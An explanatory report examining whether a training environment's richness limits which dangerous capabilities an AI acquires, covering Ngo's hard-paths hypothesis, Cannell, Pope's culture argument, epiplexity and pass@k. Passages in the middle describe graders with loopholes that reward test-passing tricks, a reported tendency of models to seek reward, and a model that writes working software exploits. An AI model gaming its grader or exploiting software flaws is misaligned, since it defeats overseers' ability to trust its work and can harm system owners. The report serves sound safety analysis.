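# Does the richness of a training environment limit which dangerous capabilities an AI can acquire?

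## The claim and the terms it uses

Modern AI systems learn abilities such as playing chess or writing French through training, rather than following rules that engineers wrote. Engineers choose data, tasks and a way of scoring, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the scores. A common claim in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI from causing serious harm, is that a learning system acquires only the capabilities its training environment can reward, so a poor environment limits how dangerous the system can become. If the claim holds, developers can decide before training which dangerous abilities a system will lack, and forecasters can work out much of the risk from the training plan.

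AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it reached superhuman strength with only the rules and no human data. But nobody expects such a program to learn to write fraudulent email, however long it trains.

The other case is a language model that learns to write and repair software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do so. According to the paper, the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

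The two cases differ in several ways. The chess program was trained on no English, it can only output chess moves, and persuasive writing would not help it win. The software model was trained on a great deal of human text, and its repair tasks share most of their steps with an attack: reading code, guessing where it breaks, and running it to check. The common claim leaves open which of these differences matters, so it has distinct versions depending on the answer. Stating these versions requires a few definitions.

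### Environment and richness

A training environment, in the broad sense used here, is everything a learner learns from, including the data, the rules of any simulated world, the other agents in it and the scoring. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment more narrowly, as an executable set of rules that determines which actions an agent can take, how the world changes in response, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. The paper helps distinguish three ways an environment in the broad sense can grow. A chess program can play another million games, which adds experience; practise winning from a knight down, which adds a task under the same rules; or take up Go, which adds a new set of rules. Only the last adds an environment in the paper's sense. The paper counts two differently coded worlds as different environments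 only if an agent acting in them could tell them apart.

Richness is how many different facts, rule sets, tasks and opponents an environment contains. It has no agreed measure. Counting worlds or tasks is easy, but near-copies inflate the count. In theory, one could measure it by the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, its Kolmogorov complexity. Zhang and colleagues call this "not operational" and treat lines of code, the practical substitute, as only a rough indicator. They prefer measures of what an agent faces: how many steps the shortest solution takes, how many actions are available at each step, how rare or delayed the feedback is, and how much rules and interfaces vary across a collection of environments.

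Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a given learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Formally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a given computing budget. A rough estimate is the area between the training error curve and the error's final level. A file of random passwords contains a lot of information in the ordinary technical sense, but a learner finds no pattern in it, so the error hardly falls and the area is close to zero.

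These candidate measures give different results even for chess. Chess is poor by description length, because its rules fit on a page, but fairly rich by the length of its games and the number of available moves. No single number shows what an environment is rich in, either. A million varied mazes could score higher than a small library on several of these measures and still contain nothing about chemistry. Finzi and colleagues note a similar limit to their own measure, which does not indicate whether the extracted structure helps with any particular task.

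### Capability, inclination and danger

Capability is what a system can do. What it tends to do is its inclination, or propensity, a distinction that Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw in almost those words. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give it a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success on a task is

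σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the long shot, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both get it wrong although either may be perfectly able to do the arithmetic.

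The claim about environments concerns only capability, but tests can confuse capability with tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate may do badly on a persuasion test. Before evaluators can infer inability from a failed test, they have to try elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out abilities a model already has.

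A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if someone or something used it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues attribute risk to the combination of capability and propensity, the tendency to use that capability. The propensity doesn't have to come from the AI system. Mythos Preview attacked software when a user directed it to, and a person with bad intentions can give such directions.

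In this report, an emergent capability is one that appears although no part of training was aimed at it. (Other writers reserve "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.) *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports an early example. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to write code.

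### Two ways of learning

Language models typically go through two stages of training, and the claim means something different in each. Pretraining comes first. The learner reads a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training minimises the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

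loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69 at that position. One that gave it 0.01 pays 4.61.

This formula doesn't specify any skills, so any ability that improves the prediction of some passage lowers the loss a little, whether it is spelling, arithmetic or keeping track of the pieces in a printed chess game. If web pages in GPT-3's training text contained code, then predicting that code well also lowered its loss, whether or not OpenAI intended this, so an ability such as writing programs can be both emergent and rewarded.

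In reinforcement learning (RL) the learner makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected reward,

J = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π,

where τ is one attempt, R(τ) its reward and π the model's current way of acting. For language models RL usually starts from a model that has already been through pretraining. The base model is the model as it stands before the RL under study.

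*From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a set of lecture notes from Oakland University, describes a common recipe for training models on mathematics and code. The model makes 16 to 64 attempts at each problem. A correct attempt gets reward 1 and an incorrect one 0, and training compares each reward r with its group through (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's mean and σ now stands for its standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the one solution that worked. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

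In RL, a model has to happen on a success before training can reinforce it. Pretraining does not have this difficulty, because the text supplies the right next token every time. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million, about one group in 62,500 does. A model has effective support for a problem if it produces full solutions often enough for training to find and reward them.

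### Measuring rare successes

Researchers need a way to tell whether a model can solve a problem rarely or not at all. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues gave the standard estimate. Draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. Averaging over problems gives the score for a whole test.

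If one of 64 attempts succeeds, the fraction C(63, 8)/C(64, 8) is 56/64, or 0.875, so pass@8 is 0.125. This is the one-in-eight chance that a random selection of 8 of the 64 attempts includes the successful one. Using the observed success rate of 1/64 to compute 1 − (1 − 1/64)⁸ instead gives about 0.118. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased low.

The choice of k can reverse the verdict on a model. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one of their example problems, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, which gives about a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts passes. For harmless uses the extra attempts may not help much, since someone has to pick the right answer out of the hundred. In a software attack, the attacker can usually find a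 working exploit by running each one.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimate assumes the attempts are independent draws from the same model and n is reasonably large relative to k. If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives exactly 0 for every k, but the true rate may be higher. For example, a model that succeeds 4.6% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 64 times in a row. Much of the dispute over what RL adds to a model depends on this difference between never observing a success and the model being unable to succeed.

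### Three versions of the claim

The **content version** holds that a learner cannot gain abilities that require facts its environment neither contains nor implies. A learner that reliably used such a fact would refute it, for instance by opening a lock with a randomly chosen code it had never seen and could not test. This version is almost undeniable, but how much it limits a learner in practice depends on how much the environment implies. The rules of chess imply a theory of openings without stating it, and AlphaZero reached strong play by computing the consequences of those rules.

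Finzi and colleagues argue that classical information theory handles this badly. By its standard measures, processing data by fixed rules adds essentially no information, yet a learner with limited computing power plainly gains something it can use. Conversely, a short secret key fully determines the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but a learner without the key cannot feasibly distinguish that output from noise. Working out what an environment implies in principle can therefore take little computation or an infeasible amount. The content version gives the most protection when the missing facts are arbitrary, like passwords, or can only be discovered by experiment, and much less when they follow from facts the learner already has.

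The **reward version** holds that a learner gains only abilities that improve its training score. This rules out more than a limit based on the information in the environment, because an environment may contain every fact needed for a skill without rewarding it. An ability that training reliably produces but that doesn't affect the score would be evidence against this version. The obvious place to look is transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks the learner wasn't trained on. If an agent trained only on chess played Go better than an untrained agent, its skill at Go would have contributed nothing to its chess results.

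According to the **reach version**, a learner gains only abilities that training can find through steps that each score better than the last. Suppose a learner has to open a lock with a ten-digit code. If the score rises with each correct digit, the learner can settle the digits one at a time and needs at most a hundred tries. If only the full code scores, a random try has one chance in ten billion. The reward for opening the lock is the same in both cases, but only the first lets the learner improve step by step. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, bases his hypotheses about general intelligence on this difference between how well an ability would score and how easily training can reach it.

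If training found an ability even though no partial form of it improved the score, that would count against the reach version. This is hard to show, because a lucky attempt can succeed without the intermediate steps, and the learner may have picked up those steps elsewhere, such as from another task in the same environment or from the base model's pretraining. A test therefore has to establish what the learner could already do before the training in question, and pass@k is used for this.

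### What "can reward" covers

The reward version, unlike the other two, becomes untestable if it counts indirect rewards. Suppose testers find an ability that nobody thought the environment rewarded. A defender of the claim can always answer that the ability came along with another skill that did raise the score, since every trained system has some rewarded skill. The claim would also be useless for forecasting, because nobody could say in advance which abilities a given environment doesn't reward, even indirectly.

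The reward version of the claim would be empty without a test that someone can apply before the results are in. One possible test is whether the training score would fall if the learner lost only the ability in question. A model trained only to repair software would seem to score just as well without the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, provided it could still find and fix the flaw. Its score would fall if the repair task also required a demonstration that the flaw is real. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a counterexample on the strict reading, but how good a one depends on which tasks were in its training. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not "explicitly" train for these skills, but the training could still have included coding tasks that rewarded something very close to them.

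Even on the strict reading, what an environment rewards can differ from what its designers meant to reward. Chen and colleagues judged programs by running them against tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. A program that gives the right output on those few inputs but fails on others gets the same mark as a correct one. If such tests supply the reward in RL, the environment rewards passing the tests, so a model can learn any trick that gets a program through them.

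Whether a model also comes to care about the grader more than the task is a question about inclination, and the evidence on it is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported such an effect, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The point about capability does not depend on the answer, because a grader with a loophole rewards skill at using the loophole whatever the model cares about. It is also hard to tell from a training run's design which traits the run will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during RL, and describes discussion of these pressures so far as relying mostly on qualitative arguments. Using the reward version of the claim to predict a system's abilities requires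 starting from the grader as built, including its loopholes.

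## The case that the environment sets the limit

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo built his argument in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* around the reach version of the claim. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can also handle tasks very different from the ones it trained on. Such a system could pick up many dangerous skills that nobody trained into it. If most environments fail to produce generality, they close off one of the main routes to those skills. Generality is not itself a dangerous capability, though, and a narrow system that only finds software flaws could still do a lot of damage.

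### Easy paths and hard paths

For any environment, Ngo asks how much better a general system would score than a narrow one, and how easily training could turn an untrained system into the general one.

He pictures both in terms of a loss landscape. Each possible setting of a model's internal numbers is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the model's loss. Training starts at some point w and repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction,

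w ← w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss, ∇L(w) its slope at w and η a number that sets the size of the step. The step depends only on the slope at the current point. If training reaches a hollow where the ground rises on every side, called a local minimum, it can get stuck there even though a much deeper valley lies elsewhere. Ngo's first question is then how low the general systems lie, and his second is whether the slopes lead down to them.

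Suppose an agent trains on a thousand fixed mazes. Each route it memorises raises its score by a thousandth. A general method for searching mazes would solve all thousand and any new maze, but a half-learned version may solve none. In that case, training would lead the agent to memorise routes instead. Once it has memorised all thousand, its score can't rise, so nothing in training favours learning the general method.

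The "easy paths hypothesis" is that in many environments, general systems score far better than narrow ones and training can reach them through a series of small improvements. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, developers will need to build in particular features. Ngo suggests competition between learning agents, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback. Ngo also endorsed a summary in the comments, which adds that the hard paths hypothesis can hold even where a general system would get the best possible score.

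Both hypotheses depend on the training method. The hills wouldn't matter to a perfect optimiser, which would always find the lowest point. Ngo assumes training methods fairly similar to current ones, and models with few built-in assumptions about the world. For the second assumption, he cites computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. A model that starts with few assumptions has to get most of what it learns to compute from its environment. But a forecaster can't tell from the environment alone which capabilities are within reach, because a better training method could find a path that current methods miss.

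### What the games showed

Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI research. Researchers trained systems on chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft, which many people had thought would require general intelligence. The systems became very good at the games but were useless at anything else. Ngo connects this with Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find intellectually hard are often easier for machines than tasks people do without thinking. He concludes that neural networks are very good at learning exactly what their feedback rewards. Large ones can even memorise random feedback.

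Ngo also gives a reason to expect this. Training loss is always measured on specific tasks, so developers have no principled way to reward a model for being good at tasks it has not seen. They can add more tasks, but never anything near the full range that a general system would have to handle. They can also use regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expects this to help, but nobody knows how far it can turn a hard path into an easy one.

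In a later interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he suggested that a system can memorise rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that a wide range of environments, long tasks or a shortage of data all demand something that gets "more out of less". In the maze example, an agent that faces a new maze every time gains nothing by memorising routes. Variety therefore removes one way of getting stuck, but it doesn't guarantee a path to the general method.

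A program trained only on Go receives no reward for anything else and usually can't output anything except Go moves, so its narrowness shows little about what a varied environment would produce. The history of game-playing programs does show that researchers have been bad at guessing which tasks require general intelligence. Ngo draws the same lesson, writing that anyone who now thinks they have found tasks that strongly encourage generality should ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers who thought the same about their own tasks.

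### Why human evolution is weak evidence

One objection is that evolution produced general intelligence in humans although nobody designed the environment for it. Ngo replies with an anthropic argument, based on the fact that observers can only exist in certain places. Beings who can ask whether their ancestral environment was good enough to produce intelligence will always find that it was, whether intelligence arises on nearly every planet with life or on almost none.

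Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, had already worked out the argument in detail, and found that its strength depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence arises on half of them if it is easy to evolve but on only one if it is hard. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whichever hypothesis is true, so the fact that it arose on Earth favours neither. The self-indication assumption adds that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The easy hypothesis has 500,000 times as many planets with observers, so one's existence favours it by that factor.

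Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second assumption has awkward consequences. For example, anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain of it. If we reject the assumption for that reason, Ngo's reply holds, but it only removes an argument for easy paths without adding one for hard paths.

Ngo accepts that human history might still support the easy paths hypothesis if people examined the ancestral environment closely and found nothing special. But he thinks they would find many special features, including large groups, the calories in cooked meat, the need to coordinate during hunts, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching, dexterous fingers and vocal ability. If general intelligence depended on having most of these at once, it would be difficult to design an environment that leads to it.

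He then proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as a human brain has, but its brain stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. The animal's body is fixed, and only the structure and content of its brain can evolve. He asks how many species would reach general intelligence within about a hundred million years, without any contact with humans. If environments with easy paths to general intelligence are common, many should.

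Ngo expects that almost any species would gain narrow skills suited to its way of life, but that most would never reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some species are too solitary for communication to matter much, and others have no limbs that could use complex tools. Still others might quickly become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would not help them. This is an informed guess, since nobody can run the experiment. Ngo notes that the anthropic problem also applies here, because chimpanzees share most of their history with humans, and even distant species may share some lucky factor, such as sexual selection.

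Real animals provide some evidence that avoids part of the problem. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom argue that observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. Finding it there makes it less likely that learning and tool use are rare accidents. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to get from those abilities to human-level ability, since an octopus brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, and all these lineages inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor.

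Unlike evolution, AI developers can also design the training environment. A system trained on human language doesn't have to invent language first. Ngo accepts this but doubts that other useful features will be as easy to supply. Even the best video games of 2020 were far from letting a character handle objects as freely as a hand can. And a system might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to reason scientifically, far more than human science offers.

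Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic about design, and think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. Much of natural selection drives things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Very deadly surroundings also make intelligence less valuable, because an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could instead set a series of gradually harder tests of abstract reasoning. This would deliberately turn a hard path into an easy one, if the engineer could tell which tests lead to general reasoning and which lead only to skill at the tests.

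### Were environments holding research back?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected in the comments on Ngo's post that environments were not holding researchers back. Nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator. More Atari games would not have helped agents that struggled with the standard set, and agents that did badly on Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, did not suffer from too few levels. OpenAI's Universe platform failed even though it gave agents a very large number of games and other computer tasks to practise on. Branwen doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was thinking of harder tasks.

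Ngo replied that slow progress on existing environments was not very useful evidence, because the question was whether different environments would bring AGI closer. He added that his post was mainly about the coming decades and that the claim about the present seemed "much weaker". He asked whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if they suddenly had algorithms ten years ahead of their time and 10,000 times as much computing power. If not, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them first.

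The two positions are compatible, because an environment can have a limit that nobody notices when the available methods fall well short of it. One of Branwen's examples illustrates the reach version. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so an agent that explores at random rarely gets a reward to learn from. The game contains and rewards everything needed to play it well, and agents still failed. But better exploration could solve the problem without changing the game, which supports Branwen's view that algorithms were the obstacle. Ngo conceded in the comments that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

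### A genius in an ancient village

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, makes the stronger claim that, in practice, the capability of a real agent with realistic computing power is "completely constrained by its training data". He argues that a genius such as John von Neumann or Albert Einstein, if raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer or a nobody. Cannell contrasts this with people in 2022, who could draw on the compressed knowledge of 100 billion human lifetimes.

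The example is persuasive about physics as a body of knowledge, since no villager could have learned quantum mechanics from anyone nearby. But stones fell and planets moved there under the same laws that Einstein studied. Much of what the child lacked came from other people's work, including centuries of observation, instruments, mathematics and reasoning. Books would have provided it, and so in principle would an enormous amount of time to experiment and think. The example therefore shows how much people with short lives depend on inherited knowledge, but leaves open how much a faster or longer-lived learner could work out from the same surroundings.

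Cannell moderates the claim in his footnotes. In one, he writes that an adult agent's capabilities depend mainly on the total computing power it has spent on learning, the quality and quantity of its data, and its architecture, which is its basic design before it learns anything. If all three matter, data alone can't determine capability, because two agents with the same data would differ if one had far more computing power to learn with. Data can still be the limiting factor in a particular case, and Cannell thinks it would be the tightest limit on an agent raised in a simple world.

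In another footnote, Cannell concedes that a hypothetical superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the world outside its simulation from a single short lifetime of observations. It would do this by simulating many possible worlds and comparing them with what it had seen. He estimates that this would take roughly the computing power of all human civilisation. Even then, he suggests, a superintelligent agent that knew only an Atari game would know humanity only through vague simulations of countless possible universes, most of them populated by aliens. A great many worlds could have produced that game, and more thinking can't determine which one did.

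### What computation can add

This last point is an instance of a general argument from information theory. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data a learner receives, and Y anything the learner computes from X. According to the data processing inequality,

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about W but never add any. Suppose a coin lands out of sight and a witness who is right three times out of four reports which side came up. The report carries about 0.19 bits of information about the coin, out of a possible 1. However long someone analyses that report, their guess will be right at most 75% of the time. A second witness would help, but a faster computer would not.

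The argument doesn't show that a simple environment can produce only simple abilities, because many abilities don't depend on a hidden fact like the coin. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine which moves win from every position, so someone with unlimited computing power would have nothing left to find out after reading them. Real players have limited computing power, and the board's 361 points allow up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements of stones, about 10¹⁷², which is far too many to check. They need shortcuts, such as recognising groups of stones that can't be captured. Computation can derive such shortcuts from the rules, as AlphaZero did in chess, and the inequality places no limit on how good they get.

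To measure how much structure computation makes available, Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity. For data X, it is the length of the program P that, within a given computing budget, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help, and it measures what still looks random to a learner with that budget.

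Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, simple worlds in which each cell in a row is on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, all equally short. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models had little to learn and quickly predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The length of an environment's rules is therefore a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from it.

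A second experiment with rule 54 shows why the structure appears. A model without enough computing power to work through all the steps has to learn regularities instead, such as patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Go players use strategic concepts for the same reason, because they can't search the whole game. Above a certain computing budget, models that worked through the intermediate steps one by one did better, and the measured structure fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short rule and applied it.

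The way data is presented also changes what a learner gets from it. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on records of chess games that listed the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Working back from the final position is harder, and the models trained that way extracted more structure. After further training on two new tasks, they were about as good as the other models at chess puzzles but significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Both groups had seen the same games, so what the models could learn to do depended on more than the facts in the data. However, both new tasks involved chess, and the experiment gives no reason to expect skills that need facts from outside the game.

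Computing power does not remove the limit set by data either. For data on which the error falls in the regular way that researchers usually observe in language models, Finzi and colleagues derive a ceiling on estimated structure when computing power is plentiful:

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where D is the size of the dataset, and β and D₀ describe how quickly error falls as data grows. If β were 0.3, twice as much data would raise the ceiling by about 62%. A collection of documents has a fixed size, so this ceiling applies to it directly. A game simulator can keep producing new games, but they only help if the learner can still learn something from them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses the same measure to argue that data a system generates for itself must be neither too simple nor too hard for the system at its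 current level. A beginner learns little from games between masters, and a master learns little from games between beginners.

This matters for dangerous capabilities because a flaw in a program can be deduced from the program's code. A system that can read the code and understands the language has all the information it needs to find the flaw, so the information argument gives no reason to think it can't. The argument does apply to an arbitrary secret such as a server's password, although the system may be able to get into the server another way.

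### Which version each author holds

Ngo holds the reach version. Under his hard paths hypothesis, training may never find a general system, even if the environment contains everything such a system needs and highly rewards generality. He also leans towards the reward version when he interprets the games as showing that networks learn exactly what their feedback rewards.

Cannell holds the content version for agents with realistic computing power. He is much more optimistic than Ngo about reach, since he expects new capabilities to emerge as developers scale up simple, general designs, and thinks the exact physics of a simulated world matters little for developing intelligence. Finzi and colleagues support a weaker content version, in which data limits what a learner can acquire and computing power determines how close it gets to that limit. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a smooth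 path to intelligence exists. Branwen's objection doesn't commit him to any of the three versions, because it concerns what was slowing researchers down in 2020.

Evidence against one of these authors' claims may therefore not count against the others'. If an agent trained in a small simulated world became good at many unfamiliar kinds of problems, that would count against Ngo's hard paths hypothesis. Cannell could accept the result as long as the agent knew nothing about the outside world beyond what its own world contained or implied.

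## The case that general skills outrun the environment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that humans have already gone far beyond what their environment rewarded. Natural selection favored only traits that helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. Being able to prove theorems or calculate a spacecraft's path didn't help anyone in the Stone Age have more children. Yet the brains that selection produced can do both, and people have used these abilities to reach the Moon.

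### From stone tools to spacecraft

On this view, hunting, making tools and dealing with rivals posed so many different problems that selection favoured brains with general methods for solving them. Those methods also worked on problems that no ancestor had met. If training an AI system on enough hard tasks has the same effect, the system could become good at dangerous tasks that nobody included in its training.

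Soares calls a sudden version of this change the "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, sets out the analogy with evolution before arguing against it. Evolution was a slow outer process that changed genes, and it produced a much faster inner process, the learning brain, whose gains soon far exceeded anything evolution had built in. In AI, the outer process would be training, and the inner process whatever learning the model does for itself.

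The argument addresses the reward version of the claim. A Stone Age hunter who lost only the capacity to learn calculus would presumably have left just as many descendants, so on the strict test selection did not reward that capacity. But it may not be possible to lose that capacity alone, because it probably depends on memory, planning and language, which the hunter used every day. Selection may therefore have rewarded all the skills that make up mathematical ability, though it did not reward mathematics itself.

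This argument does not weaken the content version of the claim. Reaching the Moon required facts about gravity, metals and fuels, which people learned by observing the world and experimenting on it. Their training environment was the whole physical world, so the example gives little reason to expect the same from an agent trained in a small simulation.

### What culture contributed

Pope objects that evolution did not train the people who went to the Moon, at least not in the relevant sense. Each person learns from birth, and a modern engineer learns surrounded by textbooks and teachers. Pope calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs", meaning two fresh copies of roughly the same learner trained on different data. An engineer's environment contains mathematics and rewards learning it through grades and salaries.

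According to Pope, in most species nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they have learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is known for studying this process, called cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations beyond what any individual could have worked out alone.

Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The estimate assumes that a brain update is as informative as a step of evolution, although Pope thinks brain updates are probably better. The exact figure means little,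 but the gap is so large that culture would still be much faster even if the inputs were badly wrong.

Mathematics took a long time to develop, which also suggests that a general brain is not enough for it. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, and writing came later still.

Pope concludes that nothing in human evolution suggests an AI system would abruptly become more general unless its training data also became broader. He expects no similar jump in AI because developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and discarding what they learned. He does allow for rapid progress in other ways, such as an AI system seeking out its own training data. His example is a system that improves at bioengineering by rapidly and repeatedly collecting and analysing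 biological data. A list of what developers put in the training environment would no longer describe what such a system learns from.

But culture can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home has access to much of the same environment as a child but doesn't learn algebra. And the first people to use algebra could not have learned it from anyone, so some learners must have produced knowledge that their teachers did not have. These learners usually added a little to what they had inherited, and the next generation started from there. In terms of the reach version, culture divided a step too long for any one learner into thousands of short ones.

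### How much anyone knows about the cause

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, disputes his account of other animals. Parents in many species teach their young or let them imitate. Animals also pass on information through hormones, conditions in the womb, symbiotic microbes and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In the monkey brain areas that researchers examined, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it. The reply takes this as evidence that monkeys have a large capacity to learn by imitation. If monkeys already had that capacity, the ability to pass on knowledge can't have been a huge unused advantage that only humans discovered.

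The reply suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process. Once people copied ideas often enough for them to spread, ideas could compete and improve much faster than genes. This process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and specialised trades. To show why the difference from Pope's account matters, the reply imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. The ancestors have more than enough capacity to pass on 128 bits, but they don't know the right string, and their abilities jump when one of them happens on it.

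The two accounts lead to different expectations for AI. If Pope is right, large jumps need a large and previously wasted source of learning, which developers would probably notice. If the story of the string is closer to the truth, a small discovery could greatly increase the capability of a system that already had the capacity to use it. The reply argues only that Pope can't dismiss the comparison while the cause remains unclear, not that either account is right.

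Evidence from living people may not settle whether human children's unusual talent for learning from others gave rise to culture. According to the reply, about ten thousand generations of genetic evolution took place in surroundings that culture had already changed, so the talent could as easily be a result of culture as its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors were unusually tame wolves.

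Human evolution is a single case in which selection for one thing produced a wide range of other abilities. It shows that this can happen, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does, especially since only a species with such abilities could ask the question. The same process shaped millions of other species, and none of them does mathematics. Predicting what training will do to an AI system requires some account of when it produces general skills rather than narrow ones.

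### Why variety might favour a general strategy

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, offers such an account as a toy model of reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about what the grader will reward and then acting on the answer. Reward-seeking is an inclination rather than a capability, but according to the post, much of the analysis also applies to other patterns of thought that help across many tasks. Checking one's work would be a harmless example.

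The model divides a system's attempts into those that use the general strategy and those that use local skills, which are tricks suited to one environment. The average reward in an environment is

R = pG + (1 − p)L,

where p is the share of attempts that use the general strategy, G is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the others. If training follows the slope of R, the pressure on the general strategy is proportional to

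p(1 − p)(G − L).

Suppose the general strategy earns an average reward of 0.5 and local skills earn 0.2. If the system uses the general strategy in one of every thousand attempts, the training pressure toward it is about 0.0003. If the system uses it in half its attempts, the pressure is 0.075, or 250 times as strong. A rare strategy therefore spreads slowly at first, even when it works much better.

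Meanwhile, the local skills improve quickly because nearly all the attempts use them. If L reaches 0.5 before the general strategy has become common, and G has not risen by then, training stops favouring the general strategy. If L rises further, training pushes the strategy out. This is how an agent that could have learned to search mazes ends up memorising routes. In a single environment, the general strategy wins only if it has a lead that the local skills are slow to close, or if the system improves at using it fast enough to overtake them.

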